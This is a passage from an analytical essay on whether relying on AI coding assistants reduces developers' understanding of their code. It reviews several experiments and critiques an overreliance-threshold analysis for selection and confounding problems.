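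Professional developers spend much of their time on programs that other people wrote. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of work in an experiment with GitHub Copilot. Fifteen graduate students added two features to an unfamiliar 3,818-line web application for recording sports data. They had 30 minutes for the first feature, without Copilot, and 30 minutes for the second, with Copilot.

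After each feature, students answered eight questions about the application, such as which files they would need to change to add an error message, which function they would check for a particular bug, and what would happen if someone removed a block of code.

With Copilot, students passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests for a feature, compared with 4.2 without it, and they finished the first part of the feature in half the time. But they scored no better on the comprehension questions, averaging 48% with Copilot and 52% without it (p = 0.59). Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but got only about a third of the comprehension points.

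With only 15 students, the margin of error around this four-point difference is roughly 11 to 16 percentage points, depending on how closely each student's two scores were related. The data are compatible with a true loss as large as the one in the Trio trial and with a modest gain, so they do not show that Copilot leaves understanding unharmed.

The order of the conditions adds to the uncertainty. Every student worked without Copilot first, so before using it they had spent half an hour in the application and taken one comprehension test, and they could guess that another was coming. Both the practice and the expectation of a test should have raised their scores with Copilot, and may have hidden a loss in comprehension. Tiredness could have lowered those scores.

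Qiao and colleagues also compared the eight students who understood the application best after using Copilot with the seven who understood it least. The top group switched from writing code to looking over code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the bottom group. The top group spent 8% of the session reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24% for the bottom group. Time spent reading AI output is therefore a doubtful sign of engagement, at least when the reader doesn't go back to the program to see how the output fits. The researchers point out that better programmers may check their code more, so the checking may not have caused the understanding.

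A second research group, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), also found little difference on average. In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, 21 developers modified an unfamiliar codebase with or without AI. According to Qiao and colleagues' summary, the two groups completed different amounts of the task but showed comparable comprehension. Oertel and colleagues cite the same experiment for its finding that developers who let AI steer their work struggled to show understanding. Both accounts can be right because, as in the Trio trial, some people may use AI in ways that leave them with little understanding while others in the same group do well, and the average may not show this difference.

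A smaller study by the same ten researchers, *ChatGPT* (Anderson, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail about how this can happen. The researchers watched ten advanced students with industry experience repair the user registration in a 35,000-line program. Five could use ChatGPT and the web, and the other five could use only the web. Afterwards, participants answered questions and sketched how the parts of the system fitted together, and two researchers rated their understanding. In each group, they rated one person high, three medium and one low. Because the two papers have the same authors and similar tasks, it is safer not to count them as independent confirmation.

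Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the repair, compared with one of the five without it. Everyone rated high succeeded, and everyone rated low failed. Of the people rated medium, two of the three with ChatGPT succeeded, but none of the three without it did. ChatGPT may have let people complete the repair with less understanding than they would otherwise have needed, though ten people are too few to be sure.

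Participants who used ChatGPT still had to work to understand the program, and both groups spent about two-thirds of their time trying to understand the problem and the code. ChatGPT could not see the files, so participants had to find the relevant ones and paste them in, and its advice was worse when they left something out. For example, one participant omitted some of the program's data definitions, and ChatGPT suggested changing the wrong definition. The participant who delegated most of the code writing never completed the repair and was the only one in the ChatGPT group with a low rating.

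### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause can account for their results.

| Task | Comparison | Time allowed | What the test covered | Result for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small programs using Trio | Chat assistant or no AI | 35 minutes | Concepts of the new library | Lower with AI |
| Tic-tac-toe variant | Agent or restricted chatbot | 50 minutes | The student's own program | Lower with the agent |
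| Features for a sports application | Copilot or no Copilot | 30 minutes per feature | The existing application | No clear difference |
| Repair of user registration | ChatGPT or no AI | Three-hour session | The existing program | Same ratings in both groups |

One likely cause is that the experiments differed in how much of the tested knowledge people would have gained by writing the code. In the Trio trial, everything on the quiz was new, and the two tasks were people's main chance to practise it. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, the questions were about code that one group had mostly written and the other had mostly received. But in the sports application, the questions covered thousands of existing lines that neither tool had written. Students had to learn about those lines by reading them, and an assistant that writes a new feature doesn't necessarily replace that reading.

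An older experiment with beginners fits this explanation. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), some learners wrote short programs with Codex, an early code-generating model, and others wrote them without it. Both groups then modified programs by hand. The Codex group scored 66% and the other group 58%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.202). The researchers had everyone start from a working solution instead of the program they had written or generated themselves, so learners who had failed the earlier task were not left with a broken one.

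The tool also affects how much people can avoid learning. Participants in the registration study had to know something about a large program before they could get useful help with it from ChatGPT. The agent in the tic-tac-toe experiment could read and change the student's files, so a student could copy out a requirement and wait. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people no longer have to stop and think about what to ask. Balepur and colleagues' result is consistent with this, but their chatbot was far more limited than an ordinary one, so they did not test whether an agent is worse than a full chat assistant.

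Time limits can shift the result in either direction. Most people in the Trio trial finished both tasks, so the two groups had seen the same material before the quiz. In the Copilot experiment, students working without Copilot passed fewer than a third of the tests in 30 minutes and may never have reached some parts of the application. Students got further with Copilot, so they may have seen more of the program while understanding each part less well. These two effects would cancel out in the average score. Shen and Tamkin had avoided this problem in the Trio trial by cutting the number of tasks from five to two.

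Differences between the tests probably matter less for the Copilot experiment than for the registration study. Average scores on the Trio and Copilot tests were both near 50%, so scores had room to rise or fall, unlike on the quiz where nearly all of White and colleagues' students did well. A three-level rating of five people per group is much cruder, because someone could lose a good deal of understanding and still be rated medium.

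The age of the models limits all these comparisons. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are several generations behind the models in use in late 2026. A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes for users to notice and fix, so they may learn less if Shen and Tamkin are right that people learn from errors. But it might also write simpler code and explain it better, which could help users understand it. Results from older tools can't show which effect would be larger.

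### What random assignment establishes

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned participants to work with or without the AI assistant, so the AI group's lower scores are unlikely to reflect weaker programmers. Random assignment gives much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey or a comparison of people who chose their own tools. The Copilot experiment lacks this protection because all its students used Copilot second.

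Shen and Tamkin gave people access to an assistant, encouraged them to use it and told them to work quickly, but did not control how much they relied on it. In the 25 recordings they had from the AI group, only 16 people asked for code, while 21 asked for an explanation. The 17-point gap is therefore an average over people who had the assistant do all the work and people who used it much like a textbook. The loss might be larger in a company where most developers delegate, and there might be none in a company where most ask about concepts.

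People who delegated to AI scored 39%, while the group without AI scored 67%. The trial doesn't show that delegation lowered scores by 28 points, because the people who chose to delegate might have scored below 67% without AI as well.

Balepur and colleagues came closer to assigning how much students relied on AI. Their chatbot users could not hand over the whole program, while their agent users could do so with a few prompts. The agent group's lower comprehension is therefore good evidence that having AI write most of a program leaves people understanding it less well, at least for students building a small game in under an hour. Students still chose how carefully to prompt the agent and review its changes, so the experiment can't show whether better habits would have closed the gap.

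To study those habits, researchers need to observe people as they work as well as test what they know at the end. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a method for doing this with people who use coding agents. The method combines their prompts, screen recordings and explanations after the task, and it scores their understanding of the solution separately from their understanding of the process that led to it. The Trio and tic-tac-toe experiments recorded much of the same behaviour, but neither estimated how much of the work the AI spared each person. They therefore can't show, for example, whether people spared 30% of the work understood more than people spared 60%.

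## Combining reliance and understanding into one diagnosis

To find out whether people who hand more work to AI understand their code less well, a researcher has to measure reliance and understanding in the same person, for the same program. Padmakumar and colleagues measured both in the 40 freelance developers in their time-pressure experiment. They used the results to sort developers into groups and to look for a level of reliance above which developers usually understand their code poorly. Sorting people who have already taken a test of understanding is fairly safe, but predicting how well other people understand their code is much harder, and 40 developers don't provide enough evidence for it.

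### The four combinations

Suppose the clinic counts an offloading score of at least 0.5 as high reliance and at least five correct answers out of ten as good understanding. Ruth and Daniel both have an offloading score of 0.6. Helen and Naomi avoided AI, so they both have a score of 0. Helen copied her program from a tutorial, and Naomi delivered her page a week late.

| Reliance | Understanding | Developer | What it suggests | What to check next |
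|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | Ruth (8 of 10) | Appropriate reliance | Whether she learned this from the work or knew it already |
| High | Poor | Daniel (2 of 10) | Possible overreliance | Whether he would have understood more without AI |
| Low | Good | Naomi (9 of 10) | Appropriate reliance, if only understanding matters | Whether AI could have saved her time |
| Low | Poor | Helen (2 of 10) | A cause other than AI | Her experience, the tutorial and the questions |

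The clinic needs both scores because Daniel and Helen did equally badly on the quiz but need different help. Daniel might do better if he questioned the assistant's code or wrote some of it himself. Helen used no AI, so telling her to use less would not help.

Helen may even have underrelied on AI if we judge reliance by understanding, since an assistant might have been able to explain the tutorial to her. Padmakumar and colleagues consider only overreliance, because they think AI is more likely to endanger a developer's understanding than to improve it. That is a reasonable starting point, but some of the developers they studied seem to have learned from the tools.

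A score that is low but above 0 doesn't fully rule out the AI as a cause. If Helen had written everything herself except the date handling, and most of the clinic's questions were about dates, that one AI-assisted step could explain her result.

Developers like Naomi don't always avoid AI on principle. Padmakumar and colleagues interviewed two people with lower offloading scores, and both said they hadn't known how to use the tools effectively. After seeing examples of other ways to work, they said they would have used AI more. If the clinic wanted its pages sooner, showing Naomi such examples might help more than showing them to someone who had considered the tools and decided against them.

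Measuring both reliance and understanding also helps compare tools. Suppose one version of an assistant won't write code until the developer has written a plan, and another adds a short explanation to every function. With either version, developers answer two more quiz questions correctly than before. Their average offloading score falls from 0.6 to 0.3 with the version that requires a plan and stays at 0.6 with the one that explains. A company that looked only at the quiz would consider the two equally good, although the explanations improved understanding just as much without giving developers more work. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a similar risk in *AI Reliance & Decision Quality*, where two interventions can seem equally effective even though one makes people override the AI more often and the other less often.

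A person's category depends heavily on where the cut-offs fall and how precise the scores are. Changing the language model could halve Daniel's offloading score to 0.3 and move him into Helen's category, where the AI is not to blame, even though he had done nothing differently. It is therefore safer to report a person's two scores alongside the label, and to treat anyone close to a cut-off as unclassified.

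### From two scores to a threshold

Padmakumar and colleagues plotted each developer's offloading score against their system recall, and set 0.33 as the threshold for good-enough recall. They expected recall to fall as offloading rose, and it did, but only weakly (correlation −0.145).

About 30% of the developers did not follow the downward trend, with moderate-to-high offloading scores and high recall. The researchers excluded them as an outlier cluster and fitted a straight line to the others, whose offloading and recall scores had a correlation of −0.440. For those developers, they defined overreliance as the level of offloading that leads to recall below 0.33.

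On a fitted line, that level is the point where the line crosses the pass mark:

Threshold = (pass mark − intercept) ÷ slope

The intercept is the line's predicted recall at an offloading score of 0, and the slope is the change in predicted recall when the score rises from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a line with an intercept of 0.55 and a slope of −0.44 gives a threshold of (0.33 − 0.55) ÷ −0.44, or 0.5.

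With a reliable threshold, the clinic could calculate offloading scores from recordings of its developers' work and pick out those who score above 0.5, without having to write or grade a quiz. Padmakumar and colleagues propose using their threshold this way, on new sessions in which nobody has measured understanding.

### How strong the relationship is

With 40 people, a correlation of −0.145 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.44 to 0.17. Developers who offload more may therefore understand their code noticeably less well, equally well or slightly better. If the true correlation is −0.145, a researcher would need around 370 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A correlation that small would also be of little use for judging individuals, because differences in offloading would account for only about 2% of the variation in recall.

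The researchers also take the correlation as evidence that their score is a valid measure of reliance, because the best of the simpler measures had a correlation of only −0.101 with recall. In a sample this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. Even a larger gap would not prove the score valid. If people can rely heavily on AI and still understand their code, as the cluster suggests, a valid measure of reliance might not predict poor understanding.

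The correlations of −0.145 and −0.440 may be based on different kinds of score. According to the caption of the chart that shows the −0.145, the researchers had converted recall to a pass or fail with a cutoff of 0.33. The −0.440 seems to come from each developer's average grade, which the plot with the fitted line uses.

Reducing grades to pass or fail usually weakens a correlation. If recall scores are roughly bell-shaped and between half and three-quarters of developers pass, a correlation of −0.145 with passing corresponds to about −0.18 to −0.20 with the average grade. The change of measure would then explain only a small part of the difference, and most of it must come from leaving out the cluster.

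### Leaving people out because of their results

Removing people who score high on both reliance and understanding makes the correlation between the two more negative among those who remain, whether or not the two are related. A small invented dataset shows why.

A hypothetical group of 16 developers has one member for each combination of four offloading scores (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and the same four recall scores. Average recall is 0.5 at every level of offloading, so the correlation is 0. The four developers who score at least 0.6 on both are then removed.

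| Offloading score | Average recall of all 16 developers | Average recall of the remaining 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The correlation among the remaining 12 is −0.39. This group still includes the light users who understood their code but not the heavy users who did, so heavy use now appears to go with poor understanding.

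The procedure also produces a threshold from these data. A line fitted to all 16 developers is flat at 0.5 and never reaches the pass mark of 0.33, but a line fitted to the remaining 12 crosses it at an offloading score of about 0.70. Anyone using that threshold would classify all four developers with a score of 0.8 as overreliant. Three of those four pass the recall test, the same proportion as at every other level of offloading.

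The effect also appears without the neat grid. In a large dataset with bell-shaped scores and no correlation between the two measures, removing the 30% of people who score above a given percentile on both leaves a correlation of about −0.34. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, because the result under study helps decide who stays in the sample.

Leaving people out can be safe when the choice doesn't depend on their recall. If a researcher removed the eight invented developers who scored at least 0.6 for offloading, whatever their recall, the correlation among the other eight would still be 0. She could also safely leave out everyone who had said before starting that they wanted to learn, provided she left out those who failed the test as well as those who passed. Padmakumar and colleagues describe their cluster by its position on the plot, which depends on recall, and they don't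 report a membership rule fixed beforehand.

An ordinary calculation for the remaining 28 or 29 developers would give a confidence interval of about −0.69 to −0.09 and a p-value of about 0.02. These would normally be good evidence of a relationship, but the calculation is valid only if nobody chose the sample by looking at the results. There may still be a real relationship among these developers, but the −0.440 can't show it, because excluding the cluster could have produced most of that value from data with no relationship.

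### Whether the cluster was learning

Padmakumar and colleagues treat the cluster separately because they conclude that its members were using AI to learn, and that high reliance is often appropriate for that purpose. In the survey after the task, five of the 11 members said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build themselves. In an interview, one of them described "not wanting to limit themselves to one line of thinking" and planning the work in a back-and-forth with the model.

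The idea is plausible. In the trial with the Python library Trio, the two people who had the assistant write their code and then asked questions about it scored very well on the quiz. If recall falls with offloading among developers in a hurry but not among developers who are learning, a single line fitted to everyone would misdescribe both groups, so it makes sense to separate them. The weakness is that the researchers separated the developers by recall and looked for evidence about their purpose afterwards.

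That evidence is weak. Six of the 11 developers in the cluster did not report using AI for features they couldn't build, so learning may not be what the group has in common. The comparison with the potentially overreliant developers is also incomplete. Four of the seven survey respondents in that group knew how to do the task alone but used AI out of habit or to save time, and the paper doesn't give the other three's reasons. If all three had used AI for features they couldn't build, they would make up 43% of that group's respondents, compared with 45% of the cluster.

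People who can't build a feature also may not want to learn how it works. Daniel, for example, might not have known how to send reminders and might not have wanted to learn. Everyone in the Trio trial was new to the library, yet those with AI learned less on average than those without it. People who don't know how to do something have the most to learn from an AI's work but are the least able to check it.

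The interviews don't resolve this. The researchers interviewed two people each from the potentially overreliant developers, the cluster, and the developers who relied less on AI. They chose the interviewees after seeing the scores, and they describe the findings as anecdotal. One cluster member's account of a planning conversation shows that someone can rely on AI heavily and stay involved, but it can't establish how the other members worked.

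Padmakumar and colleagues had already collected process and output-use labels that could test the explanation better. If the cluster was learning, its members should have asked for help with planning more often than the overreliant group, and adapted or questioned the output more often instead of reusing it directly. These labels come from the recordings and don't depend on recall, but the paper doesn't report how the two groups compare on them.

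The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how much reliance is too much for a learner. The highest offloading score in the cluster was 0.65, and that developer still understood the program well enough. Adding more people to the cluster would not reveal the limit as long as membership requires high recall. Suppose Daniel had wanted to learn, offloaded 0.7 of the work and failed the quiz. He would be evidence that 0.7 is too much for some learners, but he would appear on the plot among the overreliant developers, outside the cluster.

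### Applying the threshold to someone new

The threshold applies only to developers outside the cluster, which makes it hard to use on a new person. Daniel's recording gives an offloading score of 0.6. Whether he belongs to the cluster depends on his recall, so the clinic has to test his recall before it can apply the threshold, and once it has done that it no longer needs the threshold.

Ignoring the cluster would cause many false alarms. If the seven survey responses represent the whole overreliant group, and everyone in that group and the cluster is above the threshold, 11 of those 18 developers understand their programs. The proportion of false alarms may be lower, because some members of the cluster had only moderate offloading scores and may fall below the threshold.

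Even for people who certainly don't belong to the cluster, a line shows only the average recall at each level of offloading. Where the line crosses the pass mark of 0.33, about half of developers will score above the mark and half below. Beyond that point, the odds of passing change more slowly if individual scores are widely scattered around the line.

To illustrate the scatter around the invented line with a threshold of 0.5, suppose the line comes from 28 developers with an average offloading score of 0.35, both measures have a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation is −0.44. The published comparison between the one-hour and four-hour groups implies a similar spread of offloading scores. A developer with a score of 0.6, like Ruth or Daniel, would then have about a 60% chance of failing the recall test, so the clinic would wrongly accuse about four in ten such developers of overreliance.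 To be 80% sure that someone would fail, it would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.85.

The threshold's position is also uncertain. With these figures, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to beyond 1, the highest possible score, so the clinic couldn't tell whether Daniel's 0.6 was above or below the true threshold, or whether a threshold existed. The interval also doesn't account for any distortion from leaving people out.

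Padmakumar and colleagues report that developers above their threshold generally had recall below 0.33, and describe them as correctly identified. But the researchers set the threshold using these same developers' scores. A line fitted to 28 or 29 people partly reflects their individual quirks, such as one developer forgetting how her program stored its images, so it will nearly always fit them better than it fits anyone else. The researchers did not test the threshold on new developers, so its accuracy for the use they propose is unknown.

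Padmakumar and colleagues present the analysis as a demonstration, and it does show that a high offloading score can go with either good or poor understanding, which neither measurement could show alone. They are more cautious on their project page than in the paper, writing that the offloading score "is not meant to decide whether reliance is bad". They suggest using it to notice when effort has moved from the person to the tool, and then asking what that meant in context. The groups support this use much better than they support an automatic label.

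### A sounder version of the analysis

A better study would record each developer's purpose before the work begins. "Are you using AI to learn?" is too vague, because it combines several questions that can have different answers. A researcher could ask whether the developer could build the feature without AI, whether they want to learn how to build it, and whether they expect to maintain it later. Daniel might say that he couldn't build it without AI and doesn't want to learn how, but expects to maintain it. Those answers would be a warning sign before he had written a prompt.

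Developers should answer these questions for each feature, since someone may want to learn about calendars but not about page layouts. This would also let the researcher compare offloading and understanding feature by feature. The existing analysis uses one average for offloading and one for recall per developer. For example, a developer might leave the reminders entirely to the AI and write the calendar connection herself. She could get the same two averages whether she fails the questions about the reminders or those about the calendar, but only failing the ones about the reminders would suggest overreliance.

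The researcher would next fit a separate relationship for each purpose, keeping everyone in the group they had chosen at the start. Learners who failed the quiz would still count as learners, so the researcher could estimate from the data how much offloading is too much for learning. If the relationships were about the same, there would be no reason for separate thresholds. If recall didn't fall with offloading among learners, the researcher would report that they had no threshold within the range observed.

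All this takes many more than 40 people. With the same invented line, 200 developers would narrow the confidence interval for the threshold to between about 0.44 and 0.59. If only one developer in four used AI to learn, the researcher would have to recruit 800 to get 200 learners. If the researcher reported the interval, an employer could leave developers whose values fall inside it unlabelled instead of treating 0.49 and 0.51 as different.

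The final step is to fix the questions, grading, purposes and thresholds, and then try them on developers who played no part in setting them. The researcher would also measure their recall, but look at the results only after predicting who would fail. Suppose she tests 100 new developers, and 30 of them have poor recall. Using the threshold, she had predicted that 40 people would fail, including 18 of those 30.

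| | Poor recall | Good-enough recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Below the threshold | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Using the threshold to label developers as overreliant would produce 34 errors, with 22 developers labelled wrongly and 12 missed. Labelling nobody as overreliant would produce only 30. The threshold would still be somewhat informative, because 45% of the people above it have poor recall, compared with 20% of those below. The clinic could reasonably use it to decide whom to ask about their code first.

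The researcher should make the same predictions from the share of AI-assisted steps alone. If that share predicted poor recall in new developers equally well, the clinic could use this simpler measure.

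## Finding out whether reliance caused the poor understanding

Daniel had an assistant write most of his appointments page, and he could answer only two of ten questions about it. His reliance on AI may not be the reason, because he might have understood just as little if he had written the page himself. Inexperience, for example, could have led him both to use AI heavily and to do badly on the questions. Researchers can separate these explanations most reliably by randomly assigning how people work. The assignment helps only if it changes how much people rely on AI but nothing else that affects their understanding.

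### Experts and novices

Suppose a company employs four expert developers and four novices. The experts average 0.2 for offloading and 0.7 for recall, while the novices average 0.6 and 0.3. Within each group, people who offload more understand their code exactly as well as people who offload less.

| Developers | Offloading score | Recall scores | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 |
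| Two experts | 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Two novices | 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Two novices | 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.3 |

The correlation between offloading and recall is 0 within both the expert and novice groups, but −0.8 among all eight developers. Offloading has no effect on recall in this example, so a novice who cut her offloading from 0.6 to 0.2 would still have a recall of about 0.3. A line fitted to all eight developers would wrongly predict that her recall would rise from 0.34 to 0.66. Skill is a confounder here, a third factor that affects both reliance and the outcome.

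Confounding can also hide harm. Suppose instead that experts would have a recall of 0.9 without AI and novices 0.7, and that every 0.1 of their work that people offload lowers their recall by 0.05. If the experts offload 0.6 of their work and the novices only 0.2, perhaps because the novices don't know what the tools can do, both groups end up with a recall of 0.6. A researcher comparing them would find no difference, although AI lowered the experts' recall by 0.3 and the novices' by 0.1. A weak correlation like the −0.145 among the 40 freelancers therefore doesn't rule out a large effect.

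### Skill, tasks and motivation

Padmakumar and colleagues accepted only freelancers who had completed at least three coding projects on Upwork, which reduces differences in skill but doesn't eliminate them. Before the task, they asked the freelancers which AI tools they used, what they used them for and how much of their code AI usually wrote. The questions they list don't cover programming skill, so it is hard to tell how much skill explains the relationship between offloading and recall.

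Unfamiliar work can have the same effect on people who are equally skilled. A developer who has never connected a program to a calendar has more reason to hand that part to the AI and knows less that would help her answer questions about it. The four applications in the experiment may have created a similar problem, since each had its own ten recall questions. If one application was harder to build and also had harder questions, heavy reliance and poor recall would occur together. Comparing only developers who built the same application would avoid this, but just ten built each one.

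Motivation can shift the correlation between reliance and understanding in either direction. Someone who doesn't care how the program works may delegate the coding to AI and skip its explanations, while someone curious may use AI just as heavily, but to explore different designs.

Poor understanding can also cause reliance. Daniel might have started writing the date handling himself, lost track of it and only then given it to the assistant. A single score for the whole afternoon wouldn't show that order, but a recording might show whether he was making mistakes before he delegated the work.

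### Why a random time limit is not enough

Padmakumar and colleagues assigned developers to time limits at random, so skill and motivation should have been similar in the two groups on average. The one-hour group offloaded more, but comparing the two groups' recall would not isolate the effect of offloading, because developers with one hour also have less time to read, test and fix their code. This could lower their recall even if they never used an AI tool. The paper also doesn't report recall for each time limit.

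An experiment on a different kind of task shows that time can have this effect. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people recruited online to imagine they were city councillors. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the local water and was offering to help clean it up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay explaining whether the city should accept the offer.

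The researchers randomly gave participants 10 or 30 minutes, and varied whether and when they could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that had all the documents. Some had it for the first third of the time, some throughout, some for the last third, and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for errors and repetition. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory, for up to seven points.

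| Chatbot access | Essay, 10 min | Essay, 30 min | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People without the chatbot recalled an average of 2.11 documents after 10 minutes and 2.99 after 30. AI can't explain this difference, because neither group had access to it. Based on the published standard errors, the difference is roughly 0.56 standard deviations. If the one-hour limit lowered the freelancers' recall by as much, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.10 between offloading and recall, around two-thirds the size of the one Padmakumar and colleagues found. This is only a rough illustration, because remembering documents for half an hour is very different from building a web application.

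Zhi and colleagues varied time and access separately, so they could also compare people who had the same amount of time. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout recalled about one document fewer than those who never had it, a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that access to the chatbot reduced how much people remembered. But the researchers did not assign how much anyone relied on it, so the result doesn't show how recall changes as reliance increases.

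Zhi and colleagues conclude that having AI from the start helps people write better essays under time pressure but harms their essays when they have enough time. The evidence for harm is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The effect of access depended on the time available (p < 0.001), but no difference between essay scores at 30 minutes was significant on its own. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than those who got it at the end, but not significantly higher than those who never had it.

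The result also depends on the test, which may have been too hard to reveal a difference. Participants judged whether eight statements about the documents were right or wrong. With 30 minutes, they averaged 59.4% if they had the chatbot throughout and 57.9% if they never had it, while guessing every answer would average 50%.

In a programming experiment, a researcher could randomly assign both the time limit and the use of AI, or give everyone the same amount of time to study their finished code. She would also have to stop people from catching up during the test, as White and colleagues did by setting a short time limit on each quiz.

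### Understanding compared with what

The effect of Daniel's reliance is the difference between his score and the score he would have got if he had worked in some other way. If he would also have answered two questions correctly without AI, relying on it did not reduce his understanding. If he would have answered seven correctly, relying on it lowered his score by five. Nobody can observe both scores, because he can build the page for the first time only once. Researchers have to estimate the missing score from other people or from Daniel's other work.

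The counterfactual workflow behind Daniel's offloading score estimates an average developer's steps, so it can't show what Daniel himself would have learned. He might have learned a great deal by writing the page in seven steps, or as little as Helen did by copying her tutorial.

The comparison is harder to define if Daniel could not have built part of the page alone, such as the reminders. Suppose four of the ten questions are about reminders, and after an afternoon without AI he has a page that lacks them and gets three of the other six questions right. He scores 30% if the researcher marks the four reminder questions wrong and 50% if she leaves them out. Neither score can fairly be compared with his 20% on the complete page, because he would be answering questions about a different program, which the clinic couldn't use.

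Comparing only people who finish doesn't solve this problem, because it would bring back the difference in skill that random assignment had removed, as with the equally complete tic-tac-toe games. A researcher could instead test ideas that everyone needed for the task, whether or not they finished, as Shen and Tamkin did in the Trio trial. This would measure what people learned in general but not how well they understood their own programs.

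For someone like Daniel, it is better to compare his work with an alternative he could have completed. He could have spent a week building the reminders with a tutorial, and the gap between his score and the one he would have earned that way shows how much understanding he gave up to finish in an afternoon. He could also have used the same assistant but asked for an explanation and hints, then written the reminders himself. This second comparison is more useful if the clinic wants him to keep using AI, because he could learn from it how to use AI better. The two comparisons may give different answers, so a claim that AI "reduced his understanding" is incomplete without a stated alternative.

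### Comparing similar people, or one person twice

One way to estimate the missing score is to test people's skill beforehand and compare those with similar results. In the example of the experts and novices, a perfect test would show that offloading made no difference within either group, but real tests misclassify some people. In a larger company with the same pattern, a test that put one in four developers in the wrong group would leave a correlation of about −0.75 within each of the test's groups, hardly weaker than the original −0.8. A skill test also doesn't measure motivation, and it can't cover the person's own program because that program doesn't exist yet.

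Researchers can control for many differences between people by having each person work both with and without AI, because someone's general skill then affects both scores. They can also see whether the same people improve on more than one outcome. In the Copilot experiment in *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao et al., 2025), the 15 students' gains in performance were not significantly associated with their gains in comprehension.

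This design needs two tasks, because a developer who builds the same page twice will remember the first attempt. The tasks may not be equally difficult, and their order can matter, as it may have done in the Copilot experiment. Researchers should therefore randomise the order of the conditions and which task goes with each. Even then, the first condition can affect the second. A developer who works out how a library handles dates in the first task may benefit from that knowledge when she uses AI in the second.

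Some people also refuse to work without AI, a problem METR met when studying whether AI makes open-source developers faster. Developers from an earlier METR study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR warns that the speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks that did not enter the experiment, and is changing its design. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, a commentary on METR's update, Bowley (2026) emphasises that developers were no longer willing to work without AI.

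METR was measuring speed, but the same problem would affect a study of understanding. If the people who rely on AI most refuse to be in the group that works without it, the results will describe people who rely on it less. People should be less likely to refuse if everyone can use AI and the study changes only how they use it.

### Assigning a way of using AI

*AI literacy over tool design* (2026) describes a seven-week pilot of this kind with 33 master's students. Sixteen were randomly assigned to use a study coach built into their course notebooks, while the other 17 could use any AI tools however they liked. The coach explained code and gave increasingly specific hints but did not write code or give complete solutions. Students could have at most 25 hints and 15 minutes of AI use per session. They had to label any code that came from AI and write a short reflection at the end.

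With only 33 people, the two groups may still have differed by chance. The coach also came with several rules, so if its users understood more, the reason might be the hints, the time limit, the reflection or a combination of these. Researchers would need more groups, each with only some of the rules, to find out which ones mattered.

A change in how people use AI can also change how long they work. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) compared novices who used AI freely with novices who had to pass an "Explanation Gate", intended to make them think about the code. The two groups' programs were about equally good, but the group with the gate took 64.6 minutes on average and the other group 48.2. The study counted 36.3 minutes as active thinking with the gate, including time spent on the gate itself, and 18.5 minutes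 without it.

If the novices with the gate understood their programs better, a researcher couldn't tell whether explaining the code had helped or just spending an extra quarter of an hour on it. That might not matter to a teacher deciding whether to use the gate, since students who use it spend the extra time anyway. To study the effect of explaining, a researcher could give the other group the same extra time to read their code.

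### Encouraging people at random

Researchers can't always make people use AI in a particular way, but they can encourage it. Suppose a company randomly chooses half of its developers to see a reminder to ask the assistant about any code they don't understand. They can ignore the reminder. Among those who see it, 50% ask such questions and average recall is 0.49. Among those who don't, 30% ask and average recall is 0.45.

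Effect of asking = difference in recall ÷ difference in the share who ask

The estimate is 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 0.20. It applies only to developers who ask questions because of the reminder, and not to those who would have asked anyway or who ignore it. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The company chooses who sees the reminder at random.
- The reminder clearly increases the share of people who ask questions.
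- The reminder affects recall only by getting people to ask questions.
- The reminder doesn't discourage anyone who would otherwise have asked.
- Developers who see the reminder don't influence those who don't.

The assumption that the reminder works only through questions is the hardest to defend. The reminder might also lead people to read their code more carefully or to suspect that a test is coming. If these other effects accounted for half of the 0.04 difference in recall, the true effect of asking would be 0.10, half the estimate. Using the one-hour limit to encourage offloading has the same weakness, because the limit also leaves people less time to study their code.

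This method needs large samples because most people don't change what they do. If recall has a standard deviation of 0.2, the company would need almost 800 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04.

### Following people and organisations over time

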